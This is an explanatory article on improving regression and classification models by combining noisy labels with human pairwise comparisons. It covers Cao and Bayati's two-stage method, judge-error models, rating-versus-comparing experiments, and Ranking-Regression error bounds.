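# Refining machine-learned predictors with human comparative judgements

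## Why add human comparisons to a model already trained on labels?

To refine a predictor with human comparative judgements, developers first train a model on a large set of recorded examples. They then ask people which of two items, predictions or models is better, and use the answers to adjust the model. The approach suits problems where records are plentiful but unreliable, and where experts can recognise a poor prediction even if they cannot give the exact figure.

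### Labels, noise and underspecification

A predictor is a function that takes a description of an item and returns a value for it. The description is a list of numbers, the item's features: for a rented flat they might include the floor area, the number of bedrooms and the distance from the city centre. A label is the recorded value for one item, here the rent, and it may be wrong. Statisticians usually write the relation as

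Y = f(X) + noise,

where X stands for the features, Y for the label and f for the true function that the predictor should approximate. The noise is a random error that averages zero, and its standard deviation, σ, is the label noise. Random errors cancel as labels accumulate, though slowly. The error of a fitted model typically falls with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many. An error that pushes every label the same way never cancels.

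A predictor's mean squared error is the average squared difference between its output and the true value f(X) over new items. Real test sets contain labels rather than true values, so the error measured on them also includes the label noise variance σ², which no predictor can remove. R², the share of variance explained, is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error on test labels to the variance of those labels. It is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, and negative for a model that does worse.

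Different models can score equally well on these measures. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on data held out from training. Which predictor it returns is arbitrary, and they can behave very differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in medical imaging, language processing and several other fields, even between models whose training differed only in the random seed.

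Noisy labels make the ambiguity worse. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different but equally good models, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains how noise produces it. Noise makes the measured loss more variable, so complex models do badly on new data. The analyst then switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction perform about equally well. Rudin met the problem in a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City from dispatchers' tickets and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines, both more complex methods, did no better than logistic regression. A model simple enough to discuss with the power engineers did help, because their comments led her team to troubleshoot the dataset and refine the problem.

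The number of models that perform almost equally well is a poor guide to how much they differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks that performed almost equally well than varying the order of the data did, but those networks disagreed more about individual cases.

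### A coefficient with the wrong sign

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. A sparse linear model with d features assumes that only s of its d coefficients differ from zero, where s is much smaller than d. The features with non-zero coefficients form its support. The usual way to fit such a model is Lasso, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the labels plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A feature that improves the fit by less than it adds to the penalty gets a coefficient of exactly zero. The remaining coefficients are generally smaller than they would be under ordinary least squares, which has no penalty. Under certain conditions on the features and on the size of the true coefficients, Lasso finds the right support, but its coefficient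 estimates can still be far from the true values.

Cao and Bayati (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, illustrate this with pricing. Demand for a product depends on its price and many other features, and the price coefficient should be negative because people buy less when the price rises. Their simulation has 1,000 features, 2,000 labels and label noise of 200. Only two features matter, with true coefficients of −0.5 and 5. The fitted model estimated the coefficient of 5 as 5.87, a tolerable error, but estimated the coefficient of −0.5 as +0.47, which has the wrong sign. If that coefficient belonged to the price, a firm relying on the model would conclude that raising prices raises demand.

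The published set-up probably contains a mistake. Cao and Bayati give the features a standard deviation of 100. With that spread, least squares would estimate each coefficient to within about 0.06, so a wrong sign would almost never occur. If 100 is the variance, the typical error is about 0.63, neither published estimate is unusual, and the sign comes out wrong about one time in five. They do not name the fitting method, but an estimate of 5.87 for a true value of 5 seems more consistent with least squares than with Lasso, which pulls estimates towards zero.

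If the 100 in the example is a variance, the example also shows why a test set would not reveal the mistake. Changing only the −0.5 in the true model to +0.47 raises the expected squared error on new labels from 40,000, all of it noise, to about 40,094. On a test set of 2,000 items, chance alone moves the gap between the two models' scores by about 87 in either direction, which is nearly the size of the gap itself. Even the true model would have an R² of only 0.06. More labels would eventually settle the sign, but least squares would need roughly 9,700 to cut the chance of getting it wrong to 1 in 100. A person who knows that demand falls as prices rise can give the right sign without any more labels.

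Real data can be just as ambiguous. Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, report a study of 559 biomarkers in 81 people, 61 of them with cancer. Lasso selected 12 biomarkers and made four errors on the test samples, while a variant called uniLasso selected 9 and made three. Only two biomarkers appeared in both models. Two biomarkers in the Lasso model had coefficients with the opposite sign from when they were fitted alone, and one of these went from −0.34 to 6.25. A coefficient can legitimately change sign once correlated features enter the model, so these reversals don't prove an error.

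UniLasso prevents such reversals, which suggests that building the expected signs into the fit could be a cheaper remedy than consulting people. This works as long as the expected signs are right. Chatterjee and colleagues constructed a case in which a feature's true coefficient was negative but its coefficient when fitted alone was positive, and there uniLasso's mean squared error was about twice that of Lasso. Even a correct sign does not determine the coefficient's size. A constraint would have ruled out +0.47 for the price coefficient but most likely returned zero, which is also wrong. A firm setting prices needs to know whether the figure is −0.1, −0.5 or −2.

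### What a comparison can reveal

In a second example from Cao and Bayati, a person can supply information about the size of a value without naming a number. A manufacturer wants to predict what buyers would pay for an electric vehicle from about 50 attributes, such as battery range, charging speed and safety rating, of which perhaps five to eight matter. Its labels come from surveys or sales records, and both are noisy. Survey respondents round to figures like $40,000 or $45,000 and are influenced by prices they have seen recently, while sale prices reflect promotions, financing and trade-ins. So the firm shows a manager one configuration, a mid-tier car with a 300-mile range, a 25-minute charge and five safety stars, and asks which of two models' predictions is more plausible, $52,000 or $41,000. If the manager picks $41,000 and is right, the true value is closer to $41,000 than to $52,000,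 so it is below the midpoint of $46,500. Another question, using two predictions with a lower midpoint, would narrow the range again.

Cao and Bayati argue that comparing avoids errors from rounding and anchoring on recent prices, because the manager never has to commit to a figure. A manager who misreads the battery range will still misread it for both predictions, and choosing between $46,000 and $44,000 is much harder than the choice above. The example is hypothetical, and experiments are needed to test whether people are more accurate when they compare. The judge (whoever answers the comparisons) can also be a language model.

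What the judge's answer is worth depends on what is being compared: two items, two predictions for one item, or two whole models.

In a comparison, a person judges which of two items has the higher value. *Regression with Comparisons* (Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) gives examples such as which of two Airbnb listings costs more, which of two patients is in better health, or which of two sets of synthesis conditions yields the better material. Enough correct answers will rank the items, but they can't determine the values themselves. Nightly prices of $50, $80 and $300 produce the same answers as prices of $100, $101 and $102. Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore combine the comparisons with a small set of labels. Classification needs even less from the labels. People judge which of two items is more likely to be positive, and *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise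 Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that their answers reduce the task to finding a threshold.

Losing the scale does little harm when only the order matters. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a model trained on 9,988 comparisons scored 4% lower on the correlation ρ than a regression model trained on the same number of rated image-caption pairs, but only 1% lower on each of two rank correlations.

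When someone compares two predictions for one item, as the manager does, the options are numbers, so a correct answer gives information about scale. But each comparison covers only one item. Many different sets of coefficients give the same prediction for a given car, so determining s coefficients takes questions about at least s suitably different cars.

When comparing two whole models, a judge decides which set of coefficients is nearer the truth. If the models differ only in the price coefficient, −0.5 in one and +0.47 in the other, the answer gives direct information about that coefficient. Cao and Bayati build their theory on comparisons of coefficients because these are easier to analyse, but they consider it impractical to ask real people to make them. In their working version, the judge compares the two models' predictions on selected items, and the method then calculates the coefficients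 from the results.

### Two stages, and how they differ from reinforcement learning from human feedback

The method of Cao and Bayati uses labels to find the relevant features and comparisons to refine their coefficients. In the first stage, it fits the noisy labels with Lasso or another learning method and extracts a representation, which is a small set of relevant features or directions. For a sparse linear model, this is the support. In the second stage, it starts from the first-stage estimates and uses a judge's comparisons to correct the coefficients of those few features. If two features among 1,000 are relevant, finding them would be too much work for any judge, so the method finds them from the labels and uses the judge only to refine their two coefficients. The regression method of Xu and colleagues works in the opposite order, first building a ranking from comparisons and then using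 labels to attach numbers to it.

Developers already use human comparisons to train chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version, they first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect people's choices between alternative responses and use them to fit a reward model, which scores each response. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, combines fitting the reward model and training the language model into one step, though the preference data still define an implicit reward.

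Cao and Bayati have a different goal, which is to estimate a model's parameters. Their procedure has no reward model. Each answer updates the estimate of the coefficients and determines the next question, and the questions stop once the estimate is close enough. To make "close enough" exact, write θ* for the true coefficients and θ̂ for the estimate. For a chosen precision ε and failure probability δ, the procedure must satisfy

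P(‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the double bars denote distance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, an estimate of the price coefficient −0.5 has to land between −0.6 and −0.4 with a probability of at least 95%. The number of labels or comparisons needed to achieve this is the sample complexity, and it puts the two kinds of data on a common footing. Theoretical work on RLHF instead asks how far the reward obtained falls short of the best attainable.

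Cao and Bayati also contrast their one-at-a-time questions with the batches of preferences that RLHF collects in advance. This contrast applies only to standard RLHF, since their own reference list includes work on RLHF with actively chosen queries. A more reliable difference is that the manager's answer can be wrong, because buyers will pay a certain amount for the car whatever the manager thinks. In RLHF, the preferences themselves usually define what counts as correct.

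## Are people more accurate when they compare than when they rate?

People usually make fewer mistakes when they compare two items than when they give each one a number. But the advantage is often small, and in some experiments ratings were at least as accurate. How often a comparison goes wrong depends on the items as well as the judge, and statistical models of this date back to the 1920s.

### Models of a comparative judgement

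The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an early model in "A Law of Comparative Judgment" (1927). He assumed that each item has a quality, that a person's impression of it varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks the item that makes the stronger impression. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, use the simplest version, in which a person picks item i over item j when

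w_i − w_j + noise > 0.

Here w_i and w_j are the two qualities, and the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model with a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_i − w_j)/γ)),

where γ is the judge noise. Once their scales match, the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point, so the choice between them matters little in practice. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, let judges differ by multiplying the quality gap by a reliability weight, which is larger for more reliable judges.

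Under either model, the frequency of a judge's mistakes shows how far apart two items are, whereas perfect answers give only their order. If errors follow the logistic curve, a judge who picks i over j 73% of the time sees a gap of one γ, and one who picks i 95% of the time sees a gap of about three γ. The resulting scale is in units of judge noise, so converting it into dollars still requires labels.

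Cao and Bayati apply the same idea to predictions through a random utility model, a tool that economists use to describe choices. Each option has a utility, which is higher the closer the option is to the truth. The judge perceives that utility plus a random error and picks the option that seems better. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution with scale γ, which is convenient because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic curve. The chance of a correct answer is then

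accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−G/γ)),

where G is the gap between the two utilities. If the judge scores predictions by their absolute error, G is the difference between the two errors.

In the electric-vehicle example, if buyers would really pay $43,000, predictions of $52,000 and $41,000 are wrong by $9,000 and $2,000. The gap between these errors is $7,000, so with judge noise of $2,000 the manager picks the better prediction 97% of the time. Predictions of $46,000 and $44,000 are wrong by $3,000 and $1,000, so the gap is $2,000 and the manager's accuracy falls to 73%.

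### Why accuracy falls near the truth

A comparison is hard when the true value is close to the midpoint between the two options, even if the options are far apart. If buyers would really pay $46,000, the predictions of $52,000 and $41,000 are wrong by $6,000 and $5,000, and the manager picks the closer one only 62% of the time. A search for the true value moves the midpoint towards it, so the questions get harder as the search succeeds. When the midpoint reaches the true value, the two options are equally wrong, and the manager is equally likely to choose either.

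The accuracy-decay exponent, κ, describes how quickly this happens. Write r for the distance between the midpoint and the truth. Cao and Bayati assume that, when r is small, the utility gap is at least a constant times r^κ, with κ above 0 and no greater than 1. It follows that

accuracy − ½ ≥ c · r^κ

for some positive constant c. If the margin over chance shrinks exactly in proportion to r^κ, then with κ = 1 halving the distance halves the margin. With κ = ½ the distance has to fall to a quarter to have the same effect. The limiting case κ = 0 describes a judge whose accuracy stays above some fixed level, such as 60%, however close the midpoint gets.

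A judge who scores predictions by absolute error has κ = 1. Let the options be Δ apart and let the truth lie between them, at a distance r above the midpoint. The lower option is then wrong by Δ/2 + r and the upper one by Δ/2 − r, so the utility gap is 2r. For small gaps the logistic formula is approximately ½ + G/(4γ), which gives

accuracy ≈ ½ + r/(2γ).

The margin over chance is therefore proportional to the distance between the midpoint and the truth. With judge noise of $2,000, accuracy is 52.5% when the midpoint is $100 from the truth and 51.25% when it is $50 away. If the truth lies outside the two options, the gap stays at Δ, so options $2,000 apart can never give this manager an accuracy above 73%.

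The result doesn't depend much on using absolute error. The gap is also proportional to r near the truth for any judge whose dislike of an error grows smoothly with its size. An exponent below 1 would require the judge's preference to change abruptly at exactly the error size where the two options tie.

Cao and Bayati argue that κ should not exceed 1 because a single new label achieves κ = 1. Suppose someone drew one label and picked whichever option was closer to it. The choice would be right whenever the label fell on the same side of the midpoint as the truth. Near the truth, the chance of this exceeds one half by about 0.4r/σ if the label noise is normal, compared with 0.5r/γ for the absolute-error judge. This judge, Cao and Bayati's leading example, has the same exponent as the label used this way, so it is more accurate only if its noise is low enough, with γ less than about 1.25σ.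 Cao and Bayati expect people to do better than κ = 1 because people have other information, and they have estimated κ from the answers of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Options can also be too far apart. With a true value of $43,000, the pair $43,000 and $45,000 has the same midpoint as the pair $4,000 and $84,000. Under absolute error the gap is $2,000 for both pairs, so they should be equally hard. A real manager would probably find $4,000 and $84,000 equally absurd. Cao and Bayati allow for this with a utility that levels off as the error grows:

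u = ½ − 1/(1 + exp(−|error|)).

If the truth is 0 and the midpoint is 1, the options 0 and 2 differ in utility by 0.38, and a judge with γ = 0.1 picks correctly 98% of the time. The options −9 and 11 differ by only 0.0001, so the same judge is effectively guessing. In practice, the options should be far enough apart to distinguish, but both believable.

### Seven tasks in both formats

These models describe errors in comparisons and have no term for ratings. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless credits Thurstone's law with establishing that people are more reliable when they compare than when they rate, which only an experiment that tests both formats can show.

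Shah and colleagues ran seven such experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers randomly assigned to rate items or compare them in pairs. To measure error the same way in both formats, they turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had rated higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had known answers. For the other two, taglines and search results, "error" means the share of answers on which workers disagreed with each other. The figures below come from a revised version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), and the times are medians for a whole task.

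| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Time, comparing | Time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
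| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing gave fewer errors in six tasks out of seven, with large differences for circles and piano notes. Workers agreed slightly more about taglines when they rated them. The figures in the 2014 version were more favourable to comparing. The rating error for city distances was 46% instead of 20%, and comparing also had a lower error for taglines, at 29% against 31% for rating.

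Direct comparisons of circles were 11 percentage points more accurate than comparisons derived from the same workers' ratings. This suggests that people who see both items together don't just silently rate each one and report the larger number, because direct comparisons would then be no more accurate than derived ones.

Comparisons can produce fewer wrong answers and still give worse estimates, because a comparison gives only one bit of information while a rating gives a number. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the true values for three tasks from the answers of five randomly chosen workers, repeating this 100 times for each format and fitting a Thurstone model to the comparisons. The mean squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings for city distances, 0.444 and 0.508 for piano notes, and 0.358 and 0.350 for spelling mistakes, where the difference is well within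 the uncertainty. The analysis rescaled both sets of estimates to the range of the true values, which helped comparisons on this measure. Comparisons also ordered the items better in all three tasks.

Shah and colleagues attribute the large gain for city distances to the high error of the individual ratings. The revised figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* weaken this explanation. The estimation results are unchanged, but the difference in individual errors is now only three percentage points for city distances, compared with two for spelling mistakes.

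In their theory, n answers spread evenly over d items give each item n/d ratings, so its mean squared error is σ_c²d/n, where σ_c is the noise in a rating. The error from comparisons depends on n and d in the same way once n is large enough, so collecting more answers beyond that point doesn't change which format is more accurate. That depends on the noise in the two formats and the range of the true values. The theorem is too loose to locate the dividing line. Even at its tightest, the variance of the rating noise must be more than 80 times that of the comparison noise to guarantee that comparing is more accurate, and less than 1/5,000 of it to guarantee that rating is. More usefully, Shah and colleagues suggest trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

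### Paintings, dots and software

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings in each of three categories. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as brush technique and composition. The same experts also compared pairs of the same paintings on those aspects. They agreed more when comparing, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 when rating, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect.

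The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings, which could account for some of the difference, though Zhao and colleagues report that comparing kept its advantage when they equalised the number of judgements. The five-point scale may also have put the ratings at a disadvantage, since an expert rating 50 paintings has to give many of them the same score. There is no true quality to check against, so the study measures agreement between experts, who could agree because they share a taste, whether or not they are right.

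Xie and colleagues studied a task that has a right answer, counting dots. They used a dataset of rankings and ratings from 300 participants, who judged the number of dots in 30 images, yielding 8,700 pairwise comparisons. The researchers damaged the images in four ways, such as blurring them or whiting out a part, and had a simple computer-vision program count the dots. They then corrected the program's counts using either the participants' combined ranking or their combined ratings. Correcting with the ranking gave a more accurate order than correcting with the ratings in every scenario. This is indirect evidence about people's accuracy, because the test scores the corrected counts and not the participants' own answers.

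The evidence from software development is mixed. Many teams use story points, a score without units, to estimate the effort a programming task will take. In *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning*, Khan, Xi and colleagues (2025) asked five professionals to each rate ten tasks and compare ten pairs. Their comparisons matched the recorded story points 76% of the time, against 69.6% for orderings derived from their ratings. That difference is only about three of the 50 comparisons. The two formats also used different tasks, so the pairs may have been easier.

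Khan and colleagues then ran a second experiment with six student teams, who judged tasks from their own course projects. Some members of each team rated the tasks and others compared them. Orderings derived from the ratings agreed with each other 70% of the time on average, whereas direct comparisons agreed only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Ratings also matched the team's later joint decisions slightly more often (69% versus 65%). Different students used the two formats, and each group had only two or three people, so this is weak evidence against comparing. But it shows that comparing can't be assumed to have an advantage for every group and task.

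### Is comparing easier?

In the Mechanical Turk experiments, comparing took workers 44% to 73% as long as rating. Comparing may have been faster partly because it required fewer answers. Rating the ten photographs took 70 seconds, or 7 seconds each. Comparing them took 31 seconds. If each photograph appeared in only one pair, workers gave five answers, at about 6 seconds each.

Khan and colleagues timed individual answers and found smaller time savings. The professionals averaged 31 seconds per comparison and 38 per rating, but two of the five were slower when comparing. The students averaged 14 seconds per comparison and 15 per rating, and three of the six teams were slower when comparing. A comparison means reading two descriptions instead of one, so it can save little time when the items are long texts.

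Confidence in an answer is a poor guide to its quality. The students who compared were more confident than those who rated (4.05 versus 3.58 on a five-point scale), even though they agreed with each other less. The professionals were also more confident on average when comparing, but the whole increase came from one person.

Comparing may save too little time per answer to make up for the extra answers needed. Xi and colleagues studied how to test whether a classifier treats two groups of people equally. They calculated that the test needs twice as many compared pairs as labelled items to have the same statistical power. At the speeds Khan and colleagues measured, twice as many comparisons would take at least 60% longer than the ratings.

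### Which errors a comparison removes

Cao and Bayati claim that rounding and anchoring don't affect comparisons. This follows from their model, at least for errors that affect both options equally. If a judge overestimates every option by the same amount, the difference between any two utilities stays the same. Someone who rates two circles, filling 31% and 33% of the box, as "about 30%" might still see which is larger. The big improvements for circles and piano notes fit this account, since few people are used to expressing either in numbers.

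Mistakes in perceiving the item remain, which may explain why comparing reduced the error for spelling mistakes by only two percentage points.

A misread feature can make a judge's answers worse than chance. Suppose the manager reads a 300-mile battery range as 200 miles, and so thinks buyers would pay $37,000 for the car when they would really pay $43,000. The manager's own estimate would be about $6,000 too low. Now suppose the manager has a judge noise of $2,000 and has to choose the better of two predictions, $41,000 and $36,000. A manager who had read the range correctly would pick $41,000, the better prediction, 92% of the time. The manager who misread it thinks $41,000 is off by $4,000 and $36,000 is off by $1,000, and so picks $41,000 only 18% of the time. Asking other managers helps if they read the range correctly, but not if they all make the same mistake.

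Comparisons avoid errors in how people use a rating scale, but they don't give scores on that scale. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept some of the experts' ratings, from paintings on which the experts agreed closely, to tie the comparisons to the 1-to-5 scale. They converted the comparisons into scores by two methods. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with the ratings as anchors and 0.282 points without them.

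## How do a few labels turn a ranking into numerical predictions?

If people rank a set of items and the values of a few are known, those labels set the scale for the whole ranking. An unlabelled item ranked between two labelled ones should have a value between theirs. *Nonparametric Regression with Comparisons* (Xu, Muthakana and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in an algorithm called Ranking-Regression, which has a ranking step and a calibration step.

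### What comparisons leave undetermined

Let f be the true function and g any function that always increases, such as doubling. Then g(f(x)) puts every pair of items in the same order as f(x), so a judge who never makes a mistake gives the same answers for either function. Comparisons between items therefore identify f only up to a monotone transformation.

Other information can sometimes replace labels. Under the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models, we can estimate the gaps between items from judges' mistakes, in units of judge noise. Someone who knew the judge noise in dollars could convert those gaps to dollars, but still wouldn't know the overall price level, because adding $50,000 to every price leaves the gaps unchanged. Xu and colleagues avoid such models because they find them too restrictive.

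*Uncoupled Regression from Pairwise Comparison Data* (2019) uses another substitute, the distribution of the values. Suppose a house ranks above 60% of the others, and anonymous sales records show that 60% of prices are below $240,000. The house should be worth about $240,000, even though the records don't link any price to a particular house. However, misplacing one house in the ranking shifts the positions of others, and therefore their predicted prices.

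### Ranking-Regression on six houses

Suppose judges have ranked six houses from A, the cheapest, to F, the most expensive. Three of the houses have labels: $210,000 for B, $190,000 for D and $300,000 for F.

| House | Label | After isotonic regression | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | | 0 (see below) |
| B | 210 | 200 | 200 |
| C | none | | 200 |
| D | 190 | 200 | 200 |
| E | none | | 200 |
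| F | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The labels for B and D contradict the ranking, since B should cost no more than D. The calibration step starts by removing such contradictions with isotonic regression, the least-squares fit of numbers to a required order. It chooses fitted values ŷ that minimise

Σ (ŷ − y)²

over the labelled items, on condition that ŷ never falls as the rank rises. Here the best fit gives B and D their average, 200, and leaves F at 300. The squared changes add up to 200. Raising D to 210 and leaving B alone would also restore the order, but at a cost of 400.

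The usual way to compute the fit is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It goes through the labels in rank order, and whenever a value is lower than the one before, it replaces both with their average. If the new average is out of order with a neighbour, the algorithm includes that neighbour in the average too. If F's label had been 195, all three houses would have ended up at 198.3. Labels that already agree with the ranking stay as they are, even if they are wrong. Xie and colleagues use the same procedure to correct the scores of an existing model.

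Next, each unlabelled house takes the fitted value of the nearest labelled house below it in the ranking, so C gets 200 from B and E gets 200 from D. This rule tends to underestimate, because E could be worth anything between 200 and 300. The underestimates matter less as labels accumulate, because each one is at most the gap between two neighbouring labelled values, and the gaps add up to no more than the range of f.

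House A has no labelled house below it, so the published algorithm gives it the value 0, the middle of the theory's range of −M to M. A price of 0 makes no sense for a house, and 200 would be a better choice, since A costs no more than B. Few items have this problem when there are many labels. With 100 labels on randomly chosen items, about 1% of items rank below all of them.

To predict the price of a house outside the ranking, the algorithm finds the ranked house with the most similar features and returns its value. A new house that most resembles C gets a predicted price of 200. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues often averaged the values of the 5 or 10 most similar items instead.

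### How the error depends on labels and ranked items

The theory assumes d features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and items that cover the whole range of feature values. It also assumes that f is Lipschitz, meaning that two items' values differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their features. (Xu and colleagues also cover rougher functions.) With m labels on randomly chosen items and a perfect ranking of n items, the mean squared error is at most

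C₁ · m^(−2/3) · log²n · log m + C₂ · n^(−2/d),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants.

The label term, which contains m^(−2/3), is the known error rate of isotonic regression, and its exponent doesn't depend on the number of features. The ranking term, which contains n^(−2/d), comes from using the most similar ranked item in place of the new one. Among n items spread over d dimensions, the nearest is typically at a distance of about n^(−1/d), and squaring this distance gives n^(−2/d).

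Without a ranking, the best possible rate is m^(−2/(d+2)), which gets much worse as the number of features grows, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Ignoring constants, the error with 10 features and 1,000 labels is about 0.32, and reducing it to 0.01 would take a trillion labels. With a ranking, 1,000 labels bring the label term down to 0.01.

Xu and colleagues describe this as escaping the curse of dimensionality, but that is true only of the number of labels. For the ranking term to reach 0.01 as well, the judges would have to rank 10 billion items, which would take more than 300 billion comparisons even with an efficient sorting method. With 1,000 ranked items, the ranking term is 0.25, so beyond a few dozen labels it accounts for most of the error, and further labels help little.

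These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors. With 1,000 labels and 10 billion ranked items, the logarithmic factors alone multiply the label term by about 3,700. The theorem therefore indicates how fast the error falls, but not how large it is.

### When the ranking contains mistakes

Write ν for the share of pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order. The bound then becomes, leaving out constants and logarithms,

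m^(−2/3) + √ν + n^(−2/d).

Because of the square root, a small error rate in the ranking produces a much larger error term. If 1% of pairs are in the wrong order, √ν is 0.1, which is ten times the label term with 1,000 labels, and adding labels doesn't reduce √ν.

An extreme case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose 500 items have a low value and 500 have a high one, and the ranking swaps the top 70 of the low group with the bottom 70 of the high group. Only 4,900 pairs are in the wrong order, about 1% of the total, but 140 items, or 14%, are in the wrong group. Real ranking errors usually involve items of similar value, which adds much less error to the predictions.

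A bad ranking can make predictions worse than they would be with labels alone, so Xu and colleagues fit both Ranking-Regression and a nearest-neighbour model that uses only labels, and keep whichever does better on a separate set of labels. The √ν in the bound then becomes the smaller of √ν and the label-only rate, m^(−2/(d+2)). By this calculation, with 10 features and 1,000 labels, the ranking stops being useful when about 10% of pairs are in the wrong order.

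In practice the ranking has to come from individual comparisons. Xu and colleagues assume that the judge is right about every pair with probability at least ½ + λ, for some fixed λ above zero. This is a strong assumption, like κ = 0 in the previous section, because it has to hold even when two houses differ in price by a dollar. Under that assumption, a sorting algorithm published by Braverman and Mossel in 2009 produces a ranking in which the number of wrong pairs grows only in proportion to n. The total number of pairs grows with n², so ν is about 1/n and √ν is about n^(−1/2). With four or more features, √ν is no larger than the ranking term, so the judge's mistakes don't slow the rate. If the algorithm can choose its comparisons one at a time, it needs on the order of n log n of them.

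### Why no method can do much better

Xu and colleagues also proved that, for perfect rankings, no method can improve on m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/d) by more than constants and logarithms across all Lipschitz functions. For the ranking term, n^(−2/d), they suppose that the exact values of all n items are known. Even then, the function could have bumps between items that no method would detect.

For the label term, they construct many functions that all increase with a single feature. These functions all rank the items identically, so comparisons can't distinguish between them, and the choice depends entirely on the labels.

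The limits are less clear for noisy rankings. The proven upper bound contains √ν, but the lower bound contains only ν², or the label-only rate if that is smaller. With 1% of pairs in the wrong order, the added error could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1. The optimality result also doesn't extend to very smooth functions, which labels alone can sometimes estimate faster than isotonic regression does.

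### A linear model needs labels only for its scale

The problem is much easier if we assume that f is linear. *Interactive Linear Regression with Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm, and Xu and colleagues combined it with Ranking-Regression in a 2020 journal article.

A linear model gives item X a higher value than item X′ exactly when the sum of their feature differences, X − X′, weighted by the model's coefficients, is positive. Each comparison is therefore a training example for a classifier that predicts the judge's answer from these differences. With enough examples, a linear classifier recovers the signs of the coefficients and the ratios between them, but not their overall size, because doubling every coefficient changes none of the answers.

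Labels supply that one missing number. Let z be an item's score under the estimated direction and y its label. The scale is then

r = Σ z·y / Σ z²,

the slope of the best line through the origin. Suppose the comparisons give the direction (0.6, 0.8), and two labelled houses have scores of 1 and 2 and prices $48,000 and $101,000 above the average. In thousands of dollars, r is (48 + 202)/5 = 50, so the coefficients are 30 and 40.

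The error bound for this algorithm assumes that the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their distribution is log-concave, as the normal and uniform distributions are. If the judge makes no mistakes and the pairs are random, the mean squared error is at most of the order

1/m + d · log³m / n,

where n is now the number of comparisons. Least squares on labels alone has an error of about d/m, and choosing more informative items to label doesn't improve that rate. With 1,000 features and a target error of 0.01, least squares needs about 100,000 labels. The linear algorithm needs only about 100, but it also needs about 100,000 comparisons, or more once the logarithm is included. Random comparisons therefore replace labels at roughly one for one, which pays only if they are cheaper or more reliable.

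Choosing each comparison based on earlier answers can greatly reduce the number needed. The classifier's error then falls exponentially, and in the same example several thousand comparisons would be enough, ignoring constants. A judge who errs on a share ν of random pairs adds ν² to the bound. However, the fast classification methods work only if ν is no larger than about the target classification error.

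The 1/m term is unavoidable, even for a method that chooses which items to label. With one feature, any two positive slopes produce the same comparisons, so only labels can show which slope is right. A comparison contains no more information than exact labels for both its items, so m labels and n comparisons together are worth at most m + 2n exact labels. If m + 2n is less than d, many different sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the error can't fall below a fixed level.

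### Classification needs only a threshold

In classification, labels only have to locate the threshold between negatives and positives in the ranking. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, studied judges who never make mistakes. For points in a plane with a straight line separating the classes, their algorithm samples 30 points, asks for their labels and uses up to 30 comparisons to find the point closest to the line on each side. It then uses simple geometry to infer the labels of many other points. Each round has at least an even chance of labelling half the remaining points, so a million points should take no more than about 2,400 labels and comparisons in total. Using labels alone would, in the worst case, require labelling nearly every point.

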